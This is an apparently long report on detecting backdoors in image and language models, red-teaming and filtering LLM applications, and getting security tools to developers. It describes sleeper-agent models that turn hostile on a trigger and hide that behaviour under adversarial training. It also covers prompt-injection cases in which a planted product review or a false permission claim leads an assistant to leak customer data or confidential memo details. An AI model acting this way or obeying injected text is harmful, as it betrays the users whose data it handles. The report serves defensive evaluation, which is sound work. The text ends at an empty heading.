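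The search assumes that the trigger is a small patch that works on any image. A trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture needs a large mask, and one that works only on pictures of trucks will not show up when the search requires a trigger that converts images of every class. A clean model can also fail the test. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that models learn by themselves, such as linking cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts too, so an alarm from a clean model can still point to a weakness worth fixing.

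A person may struggle to interpret the reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, teams recovered triggers from one backdoored image model, and 100 volunteers tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, recognition ranged from 5% to 27%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

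### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. NIST and other test teams trained sets of clean and backdoored models. Research teams then submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the researchers had never seen. Testing began with image classifiers and later covered text classification, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and language models.

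Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction did best. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for unusual statistics without running the model on any input. It is fast and worked best when the detector could learn from many examples of clean and backdoored models, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

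Detectors often learned patterns specific to one round. They worked fairly well when the model architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and number of passes through the data. A method built for images needed a lot of work before it was usable on text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, though the gain didn't always hold on new models.

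The programme also tested whether detectors would notice a backdoor that works only some of the time, which may be all an attacker needs if a model has many users. The testers measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For models that answer questions about a text, ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were less reliable. In a language-model round, the best detector from each of four teams scored 1 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' scores varied widely and the worst was close to 0.5. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that a perfect score on the standard test does not guarantee that a detector will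 find less reliable backdoors.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem because the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. They had not evaluated models above roughly seven billion parameters.

### Scanners for language models

Trigger reconstruction is harder in text than in images, partly because there are so many possible words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger has about 3 × 10²² possible forms. Several scanners published in 2026 avoid searching them all.

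Microsoft's is the best documented. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works on a model's files, without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings.
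2. Find fragments that recur in the output.
3. Cut the fragments into candidate triggers and place each one before ordinary prompts.
4. Score each candidate by three signs. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its usual answer.

The scanner then returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't have to recover the exact text, since part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In a small model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

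Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate, without giving a figure, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor always gave the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. On a public repository with a million clean models, a 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms.

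Microsoft says the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on their own backdoor, only one of 512 outputs leaked that data.

Their alternative starts with a public model that the tester believes to be clean. The tester trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The tester then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and examines the prompts on which they differ most.

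One of the test backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the two models and measured how near the top the relevant groups came. For this backdoor, the ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order gives about 0.18. A sleeper agent, a model that turns hostile when its prompt contains a certain marker, was harder to detect, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method gives the tester a list of suspicious topics, not a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor. It also works only if the set of prompts contains something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them, but that may not be true for an obscure trigger.

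Weight analysis has made some progress too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the parameters alone and recovered a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models tested had only about 360 million parameters, and the figure doesn't measure false alarms. An attacker who knew the method could also train a model so that other tokens outranked the trigger. Given TrojAI's experience, the result needs to be repeated on much larger models.

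For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters, small add-ons that change a model's style or subject. It raised no false alarms in its control tests, each with 120 clean adapters trained under the same settings as the backdoored ones. This control is stricter than a random collection of clean models, because the detector can't use training settings to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones.

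These results come mainly from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, often with a short, fixed phrase as the trigger. Real triggers could depend on meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Matsuoka writes that a trigger may also build up over several turns of a conversation or depend on which tools the model can use, so passing a test in a chat window doesn't show that the same model is safe to use in another system.

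Before relying on any scanner, a developer should run it on a model with a known backdoor. Gaperon-8B is a convenient choice because its makers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining that switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal bypasses the part of the network's activity that normally represents language, so a check that looked there for signs of French would miss it.

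### Watching a model in use

Some checks work while a model is running. STRIP, designed for image classifiers, blends each input with several other images in turn. The model's prediction for a normal image varies with the blend, but a trigger tends to force the same prediction. STRIP needs only the model's scores, so it also works on models offered as a web service.

A developer with access to a model's internals can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes detected triggered behaviour in a known sleeper agent with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. TrojAI's testers did train their probes on the triggers, and those probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's text was meant to follow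 the trigger immediately and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. A probe can raise an alarm only after someone has submitted the trigger, so it can help stop an attack in progress but can't rule out a backdoor beforehand.

### After an alarm

A developer who finds poisoned data in the training set can remove it and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on it. Training the affected model further on clean data takes less computation but is much less certain to remove the effects of the poisoning. In the original sleeper-agent experiments, backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, which hid the behaviour from testers.

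The safest response to a suspected backdoor in a downloaded model is to use a different model. Reese and colleagues note that throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. TrojAI's last rounds tested ways to repair a model by retraining it, removing parts of the network or cleaning its inputs. These repairs reduced the attack success rate, but nobody could show that a repaired model was completely clean. Blocking the exact trigger phrase is not enough, since a shortened version can still set off the backdoor.

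## Testing and filtering language-model applications

Developers who build on a language model can test it with a scanner, which sends attack prompts before release and measures how many succeed. They can also add a runtime filter, which checks requests and replies while the application is in use. Both require a person or program to judge whether text is harmful, and many errors come from that judgment.

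### Why the older libraries don't carry over

The libraries for image classifiers rely on a perturbation budget and a correct label for each input. A chat system has neither, because an attacker can write anything and the chatbot can refuse, comply or partly comply in many ways. The developer has to define which replies are failures, and the definition depends on the application. For example, instructions for picking a lock may be fine in a training tool for locksmiths but not in a bank's chatbot.

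Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) noted in *garak* that security teams could use ART for image systems, but for language models they had to rely on code from individual research papers or write their own.

Language-model applications also face prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the instructions in a message to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in outside content, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

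In one of their test cases, a customer asks a shopping assistant to look at product reviews and summarise recent orders. The attacker is a seller who can post a review but can't see the customer's orders. If the review contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, it may email the customer's data to the seller. The customer has made an ordinary request, and the assistant has used only the permissions it already had.

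The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's request and the review as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. The damage depends on what the application lets the model do. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't leak data by email. Testers therefore need to examine the whole application as well as the model's replies, which may incorrectly report that data was sent or omit that it was.

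### A scan with garak

garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, is a free Python program from NVIDIA. Its design follows Nmap, a program that finds services on a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. A scan has five steps:

1. The developer specifies the target, which can be a downloaded model, a commercial service or any other program that takes in text and returns text.
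2. The developer chooses probes, each with prompts designed to cause one kind of failure.
3. garak sends the prompts and records the replies. Optional "buffs" can first paraphrase or re-encode the prompts.
4. A detector judges whether each attack succeeded.
5. garak calculates the attack success rate for each probe and produces a report.

One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker could register a malicious package under one of the invented names and wait for programmers to install it. The probe prompts the model for code, and the detector checks the package names in the reply against public indexes such as PyPI.

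Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a prompt, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and E is 1 if the detector counts the attack as a success and 0 if it doesn't. The rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the model. Erez and colleagues found that 82% of garak's detectors used fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases, and the rest used models.

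garak saves a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary as a web page. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe and notes that the web page doesn't show individual failures. Developers have to open the logs to read them, and should do so before acting on a high rate.

NVIDIA says it uses garak as a "highest-priority assessment" of its models before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company no credit for this under its criterion for open-ended testing by outsiders, because garak collects known types of attack and the criterion requires experts who look for new ones. garak can go somewhat beyond its stored prompts by using a second model to write new ones in response to the target's replies. A good result does not rule out that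 someone poisoned the model, so poisoning requires separate checks.

### PyRIT and attacks over several turns

Microsoft's AI Red Team built PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Toolkit) to test the company's own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that the team had too many products, with too many kinds of risk, to test them all by hand.

garak mostly sends prepared prompts, whereas PyRIT can hold a conversation. The tester writes a goal, and an attacking model writes the first message. After the target replies, a scoring model decides whether the attack has reached the goal and whether to continue. If it continues, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next message. This can find failures that appear only after several turns. Testers can edit the instructions for both models, and "converters" translate or re-encode the messages.

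*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) recommends garak for teams that want a broad, ready-made set of tests for many applications, and PyRIT for teams that write their own tests. It warns that writing them takes considerable skill with prompts. Both tools have changed since that comparison, but according to *AMT-X* (2026), they still rely on a single general-purpose judge to decide whether an attack succeeded.

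Other options include Mozilla's 0DIN scanner and Promptfoo. Promptfoo's users describe their tests in a configuration file, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the tool among the most widely adopted. Microsoft's red team has released RAMPART, a framework for continuously testing AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) during development.

### How a judge's errors change the score

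*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that wrongly counted many refusals as successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules. The judge searched replies for the harmful phrase and counted matches as successes, but most of the matches were refusals that quoted the phrase.

Let π be the true share of attacks that succeed, η the probability that the judge recognises a success, and φ the probability that it flags a harmless reply. The scanner will report an average success rate of

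πη + (1 − π)φ

and the share of reported successes that are real is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that the phrase-matching judges most such tools use by default flag about 90% of successful attacks (η ≈ 0.9) and about 30% of failed ones (φ ≈ 0.3). If 5% of attacks really succeed, the scanner reports a success rate of 33%, and only 14% of the reported successes are real. A developer who then fixed every weakness would see the reported rate fall only from 33% to 30%, and might conclude that the work had achieved almost nothing.

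A tester who knows η and φ can correct the reported rate r:

π = (r − φ) / (η − φ)

With r = 0.33, this gives the correct 5%. If the true φ were 0.28, however, the answer would be 8%. The correction therefore needs a good estimate of φ from hand-labelled replies. The tester should label some replies that the judge passed as well as some it flagged, because missed successes appear only among those it passed.

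### What comparisons of scanners have found

Zhou and colleagues have built a benchmark for testing the scanners. It contains ten open-source applications and 46 attack scenarios, with connections for PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode. In each scenario, a separate program, rather than the scanner, checks whether the attack worked, for example by searching outgoing email for customer data.

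Zhou and colleagues have published only two case studies, both using Promptfoo, so the benchmark doesn't yet show which scanner is best. In one, ten messages failed to make a coding agent reveal a secret key. In the other, a workplace assistant disclosed three details from a confidential memo after five messages, one of which falsely claimed that a project lead had given permission. They stress that a failed attack doesn't show that the agent is secure, since a different scanner might have succeeded.

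The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automated judges to assess the same replies from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under two kinds of attack. For one attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance.

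| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies, most of them fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

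All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but most of these were obvious refusals. They disagreed on 39 of the 48 replies that the human had labelled harmful. A high overall agreement rate is therefore little evidence of how well a judge recognises harmful replies.

The threshold for success changed the measured success rate too. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They recommend stating the definition of harm, the judge and the threshold, and checking the judge against a small labelled sample.

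Erez and colleagues tested garak's detectors. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then had Grok-4.1, a general language model, judge the same replies. Grok and garak's detectors disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. GPT-5.2 provided the reference answers for the 22 categories. garak's detectors matched those answers 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89%.

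Results varied widely between categories. garak's detectors matched the reference on 90.3% of replies in the test for invented packages, where they could look up the names, but on only 20.7% in the test for malware and 2.0% in the test for misleading claims. They did better than Grok in four categories.

Replacing every detector with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the detectors that would improve most raised accuracy to 88.6% for an extra $1.66. The reference answers came from GPT-5.2 and were imperfect, since it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make the same mistakes, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is.

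Brokman and colleagues had found similar problems in 2024, when they compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on four models. The tools' judges were wrong about whether an attack had succeeded in up to 37% of cases, though judges based on language models were generally more reliable than fixed rules. Giskard's rule counted any reply containing "unethical" as a refusal, including one that expressed willingness to produce unethical content. PyRIT's judge counted a reply as a refusal even though it also contained the forbidden answer.

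The scanners can't be ranked by their 2024 success rates because they used different prompts and different judges. On one model, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 73% of the time and PyRIT's succeeded 8% of the time.

Testers can avoid some of these errors by designing attacks whose success a program can check exactly. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. To test for indirect prompt injection, the scanner has an agent summarise a document containing a hidden instruction to end the reply with a certain marker. If the marker appears, the agent probably obeyed, although it might only have quoted the instruction. The method is less useful for testing whether an agent shows one customer's data to another, because the tester has to know who was entitled to see the data.

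### Random variation

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Testers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Erez and colleagues used that setting but still ran every scan three times, because commercial services can give different replies even at zero. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a study that used garak, also sampled each probe three times.

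Testing a prompt three times can easily miss a rare failure. If the prompt works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it three times has a 6% chance of seeing it work. An attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. For a serious failure, testers should report an attacker's chance of success within a realistic number of attempts as well as the average rate.

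Results also vary with the choice of prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If a scan with 100 different prompts gives a rate of 16% after an update, the increase could be due to chance. Using the same prompts before and after the update makes the comparison more precise. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) advises testing in cycles, particularly after a change to the application's structure.

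### Runtime filters

A runtime filter takes in a piece of text and returns a verdict, often with a category of harm or a score for each category. The application then passes, blocks or alters the text. Developers can put filters at several points:

- before the model, to check the user's message
- between the model and outside content, to check documents and the results of tools
- after the model, to check the reply
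- around an agent's actions, to check network requests or changes to its stored memory

Help Net Security's *20 open-source cybersecurity tools to keep your team ready for anything* describes several recent examples. OWASP Agent Memory Guard checks everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, and Pipelock controls traffic between an agent and the network. Kiji Privacy Proxy masks personal information before a prompt leaves the company. The article gives no error rates for these tools.

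The labels from Wan and colleagues give a rough measure of two widely available filter models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation. Of the 1,040 replies, 48 were harmful.

| Filter model | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 20 of 992 (2%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 of 48 (73%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) |

OpenAI Moderation did badly partly because it has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses. It also classified each reply without the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A developer should check that a filter's categories cover the harms that matter in the application.

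These figures are only a rough guide to how the filters would perform in live use. Wan and colleagues tested them on stored replies, relied on one person's labels, and left out part of the standard prompt template for Llama Guard 3. All the replies were to harmful requests, so the false-alarm rates could be quite different for ordinary conversations.

Filters generally stop far fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them, so the application should also limit what the model can do. For example, a malicious review could contain instructions for a shopping assistant to email the customer's data to a seller. A filter that checks only the assistant's final reply would miss this leak, because the data leaves in the email. If the assistant can send email only to the customer, the review can't cause this leak, even if a filter misses the instructions.

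Developers can measure a filter's effect by running the same attack scan with and without it. The scanner garak connects to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filtering software, for this purpose. Developers should also run the filter on a sample of normal traffic, since a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on an attack scan.

### When most flags are false alarms

AI-Infra-Guard also checks agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. A malicious skill might steal passwords or contain hidden instructions for the agent. The scanner has a language model read the package, without running it, and judge whether its contents match its stated purpose.

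Yang and colleagues report that the scanner's false positive rate, the share of clean items it flags, ranges from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on which language model it uses. As with detectors for adversarial examples, the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the items are malicious. The highest rate therefore does not by itself show that close to one flag in five is a waste of time, as Zorz (2026) concludes in *AI-Infra-Guard*.

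Suppose a company scans 1,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious, and the scanner detects 90% of the malicious ones.

| | False positive rate of 1.20% | False positive rate of 18.67% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Clean skills flagged, out of 980 | 12 | 183 |
| Total flags | 30 | 201 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 9% |

At the higher rate, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. With the detection rates that Yang and colleagues measured, 96.4% and 99.0%, the shares of flags that are correct would change only to 62% and 10%.

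On the scanner's own benchmark, a much larger share of its flags were correct: 92.6% with the model that has the 18.67% false positive rate. The published figures imply that about 70% of the benchmark's skills were malicious, compared with 2% in this example, so a much smaller share of the skills were clean and could cause false alarms.

The 1.20% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it may be based on only two false alarms. All the published rates are consistent with a test on 390 malicious and 166 clean skills, and two of 166 is 1.20%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 4%, and at that rate fewer than a third of the flags in the example would be correct.

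*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that staff at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each false alarm from an ordinary code scanner. If false alarms about skills take as long to check, 12 would take two to four hours and 183 would take 30 to 61 hours.

A second check on the flagged skills can remove most of the false alarms. If it had a 90% detection rate and a 1.20% false positive rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first check, it would reduce the 201 flags to about 18, of which 16 would be correct. It would also miss about two of the malicious skills that the first check had found. Two language models probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

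Skills that the scanner passes can still be malicious, partly because an attacker can add text to mislead the model reading them. The AI-Infra-Guard team told Zorz that its protection against this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The open-source version has no login but holds the access keys for the models it tests, so the team recommends restricting access with a firewall and a password-protected proxy.

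## Getting tools to the developers who need them

A free tool helps only developers who know it exists and have a reason to run it. The main studies of what developers know and use appeared between 2020 and 2023, before most companies had built anything on a language model, so their figures may be out of date.

### What the studies found

The earliest study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from a team at Microsoft. They interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect more concern about attacks. Even so, only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign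 staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. The share of all developers who knew about attacks was probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including ART's own, and nine people declined to take part for reasons such as knowing too little about the subject. Twenty-four participants said someone had got around their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model, and two of those five doubted that the incident was deliberate.

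Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, avoided that recruitment problem by hiring 21 data scientists and data engineers through a freelancing site for interviews about their work, without mentioning security in the advertisement. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. One had tested a model against them before release, and one had put a defence in place. None knew of any tool for the purpose, although CleverHans, Foolbox and ART had all been free for years. That result is unlikely to be chance, because if one developer in five had known of such a tool, a random sample of 21 would have missed them all less than 1% of the time. However, freelancers aren't typical of all developers, and 21 interviews can't give a reliable percentage.

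Later studies provide less evidence on this question. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. That contrast is weak, because one of the two tests for machine learning only just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). Other researchers have studied people who already attack models for a living or for research. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), for instance, draws on 22 interviews about red-teaming language models. Such interviews can show how testers work, but they can't be used to estimate how many developers never test their models.

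*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats the finding that research seldom reaches practitioners, but it relies on the older studies, so it adds no new evidence that the problem persists. Awareness has probably risen since 2023, at least of prompt injection and jailbreaks. It is unclear whether more developers now run a test, but repeating the interviews by Mink and colleagues would be a fairly easy way to find out.

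### Why the tools go unused

Developers can't look for a tool against a threat they have never heard of. Most of the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned their trade from university courses, online courses and coworkers, and these sources rarely covered attacks on models. They got what they knew about the subject from podcasts, blogs and social media, which covered attacks more than defences. Three had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a defence.

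Partial knowledge also misled people. One developer's company offered its models through a public web interface, which was enough for a black-box attack, but the developer believed that an attacker would need to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. In interviews by Kumar and colleagues, many security staff wrongly assumed that TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against such attacks because large companies had released them.

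A team may know about the threat and still have nobody whose job is to deal with it. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that the security department would handle attacks on their models, but several had never worked with it. Firms that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to make those models robust. Most of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) held a model's developers primarily responsible for its security. One argued that the weakness lies in the whole system, so the organisation that deploys it should be responsible. This is a good argument for prompt injection, since the damage depends on what the application lets the model do. But a supplier can still test things that its customers can't, such as the training data.

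Many tools also suit researchers better than working developers. One person Mink and colleagues interviewed guessed that one practitioner in ten could read the academic papers, and another said that reproducing a paper's results was never straightforward. The tools' coverage also doesn't match what many developers need. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, but the libraries offer far more attacks for evasion, which uses adversarial examples, than for poisoning. Only a few of the 21 freelancers worked mainly with images. The rest were forecasting sales, sorting documents or predicting prices, and could have used little of a library built around image classifiers.

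Finally, hardly any of the developers were required to test their models' security. The freelancers learned what their projects, clients and employers required, and only one, a military contractor, had ever been given a task that included attacks on models. Without a requirement, developers weigh testing against deadlines and defences against lost accuracy. A developer of financial models said that his bank clients would not accept any loss of accuracy because it would cost them money.

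Companies that sell security services give a similar account. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 50 AI security providers for its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Around half said interest is low when clients think their existing security is sufficient or underestimate the risk. When asked what would lead them to offer more, 70% chose higher client demand and 51% chose legislation. These firms would profit from both, so their answers are better evidence of what drives sales than of what would make models safer.

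Some developers have good reasons not to test. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common argument against worrying about poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. That may well be right for a hospital that trains only on its own clinical studies. A campaign to get every model tested would waste effort on such cases, so a tool's guide should begin by helping developers decide whether they need the tool.

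Each obstacle needs its own remedy. Better documentation won't help a team where nobody is assigned to do testing, and requiring tests will produce poor ones if the only available tool doesn't fit the model.

### Six ways to deliver a tool

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Effort for the developer | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry, such as PyPI | People already looking for a tool | Choose a library, install it, wrap the model and write the test | When the developer installs a newer version |
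| Function inside a machine-learning framework | Most people who build models with that framework | A few lines of code, plus the choice of a threat model | With the next upgrade of the framework |
| Automatic check in a build pipeline | Everyone on the team, including people who know nothing about attacks | One person sets it up, and the others deal with failures | When the person in charge of the pipeline changes the version |
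| Cloud service | The provider's customers, including firms with no specialists | Switch it on and usually pay for it | The provider updates it for everyone at once |
| Model hub | People who download finished models | Read the published result | When the hub repeats the test |
| Course with worked notebooks | Students and people new to the field | Hours or days | Only if the learner comes back |

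Nearly all the libraries are now in registries. These take little effort for a maintainer to use and let a developer pin the exact version, which makes tests repeatable. But developers have to look for the libraries, and none of the 21 freelancers had done so. When Mink and colleagues asked how they would protect a model, one said he would search for Python packages with protection built in, and another said he would start with the functions in Google Cloud, where he already ran his models. Many agreed that defences would be much easier to use inside the libraries and platforms they already had. The question was hypothetical, though, and people don't always use a function that is available to them.

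A function inside PyTorch or TensorFlow would be visible to far more developers than a separate library. However, the framework's maintainers would have to keep it working and add new attacks, perhaps for years after the contributor lost interest. A poor default setting in the framework would also affect thousands of tests. Cinà and colleagues found that ART's version of one attack did much worse than the original because of its default number of starting points.

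A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that run whenever someone changes a program, usually to test it and then release it. Kumar and colleagues proposed adding attacks on models to these steps so that engineers wouldn't have to learn a separate procedure. For an image classifier, the pipeline could run PGD on 1,000 fixed test images after each training run and stop the release if robust accuracy fell below a chosen limit. Ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images take 10,000 forward and backward passes. Ordinary training takes 50,000 to go through CIFAR-10's training set once, so the check would add little computation. The full AutoAttack can need thousands of passes for a single image that resists it, so a team could run it only before major releases.

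The check should use the same images in every run. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 44% and the check fails below 42%. With a fresh random sample of 1,000 images each time, the standard error is 1.57 percentage points, so an unchanged model would fail in about 10% of runs. Developers who see that many false failures will soon switch the check off. Fixed images remove most of this variation, but the team should replace them occasionally to avoid tuning the model to them.

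For a team that trains its own models, a pipeline check looks like the best of the six options. It makes someone responsible for the task and makes the test a requirement, neither of which a better library can do. The team still needs one person who understands the threat model, and the check can't replace an adaptive attack designed for an unusual defence.

Cloud services suit firms without such a person. Ten of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study already rented their machine learning from a provider. Since the provider controls updates, it can add a new attack to every customer's tests on the same day. A customer's score may then drop even though its model hasn't changed, so providers should show the test version beside each result and let customers rerun the previous version.

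Courses reach people before they have formed habits. Kakkad and colleagues built two short exercises in which students trained a bakery's chatbot and then poisoned it so that it misclassified a cookie. Fifteen students tried them. Most had taken part in security competitions before, where nine had practised attacks on websites but only one had encountered adversarial machine learning. None of the 12 professionals in the same paper had used security competitions to learn about adversarial machine learning. After the exercises, more of the students agreed that machine learning and security were connected, but the study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the students could test a model.

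Many businesses have no model of their own to test. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered 350 UK businesses that used AI or planned to, and was not representative of businesses in general. For every type of AI, buying a finished product was the most common way of getting it. Among those already using AI, 47% had no security practices specific to it. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. A short list of test results to request from suppliers would be more useful to these businesses than lessons in using ART, which would achieve very little.

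### Model hubs and their owners

A model hub is a website where people publish trained models for others to download. Developers visit it just before choosing a model, so it is a good place to publish test results. The hub could run a standard attack on each popular image classifier, or a garak scan on each language model, and show the result on the model's page. It could also scan the uploaded files for hidden commands. Standard results are useful only for a first selection, because the hub's operators can't know how each developer will use a model or who might attack it.

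If a hub changes owners, the licences of models other people uploaded stay the same. But the new owner can decide which tests run, where the results appear, which outside tools connect to the site and who sees the detailed download figures.

If a hub's owner also makes a scanner, it could give that scanner a far larger audience by running it on every new language model. It could also make rival scanners harder to use on the hub. An owner that publishes models would be grading them alongside its competitors' models. Publishing the test code and letting outsiders repeat the tests would make bias easier to detect. Maintainers of other tools should keep a copy of their tools on a registry that the hub's owner doesn't control.

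### HEART, a smaller version of ART

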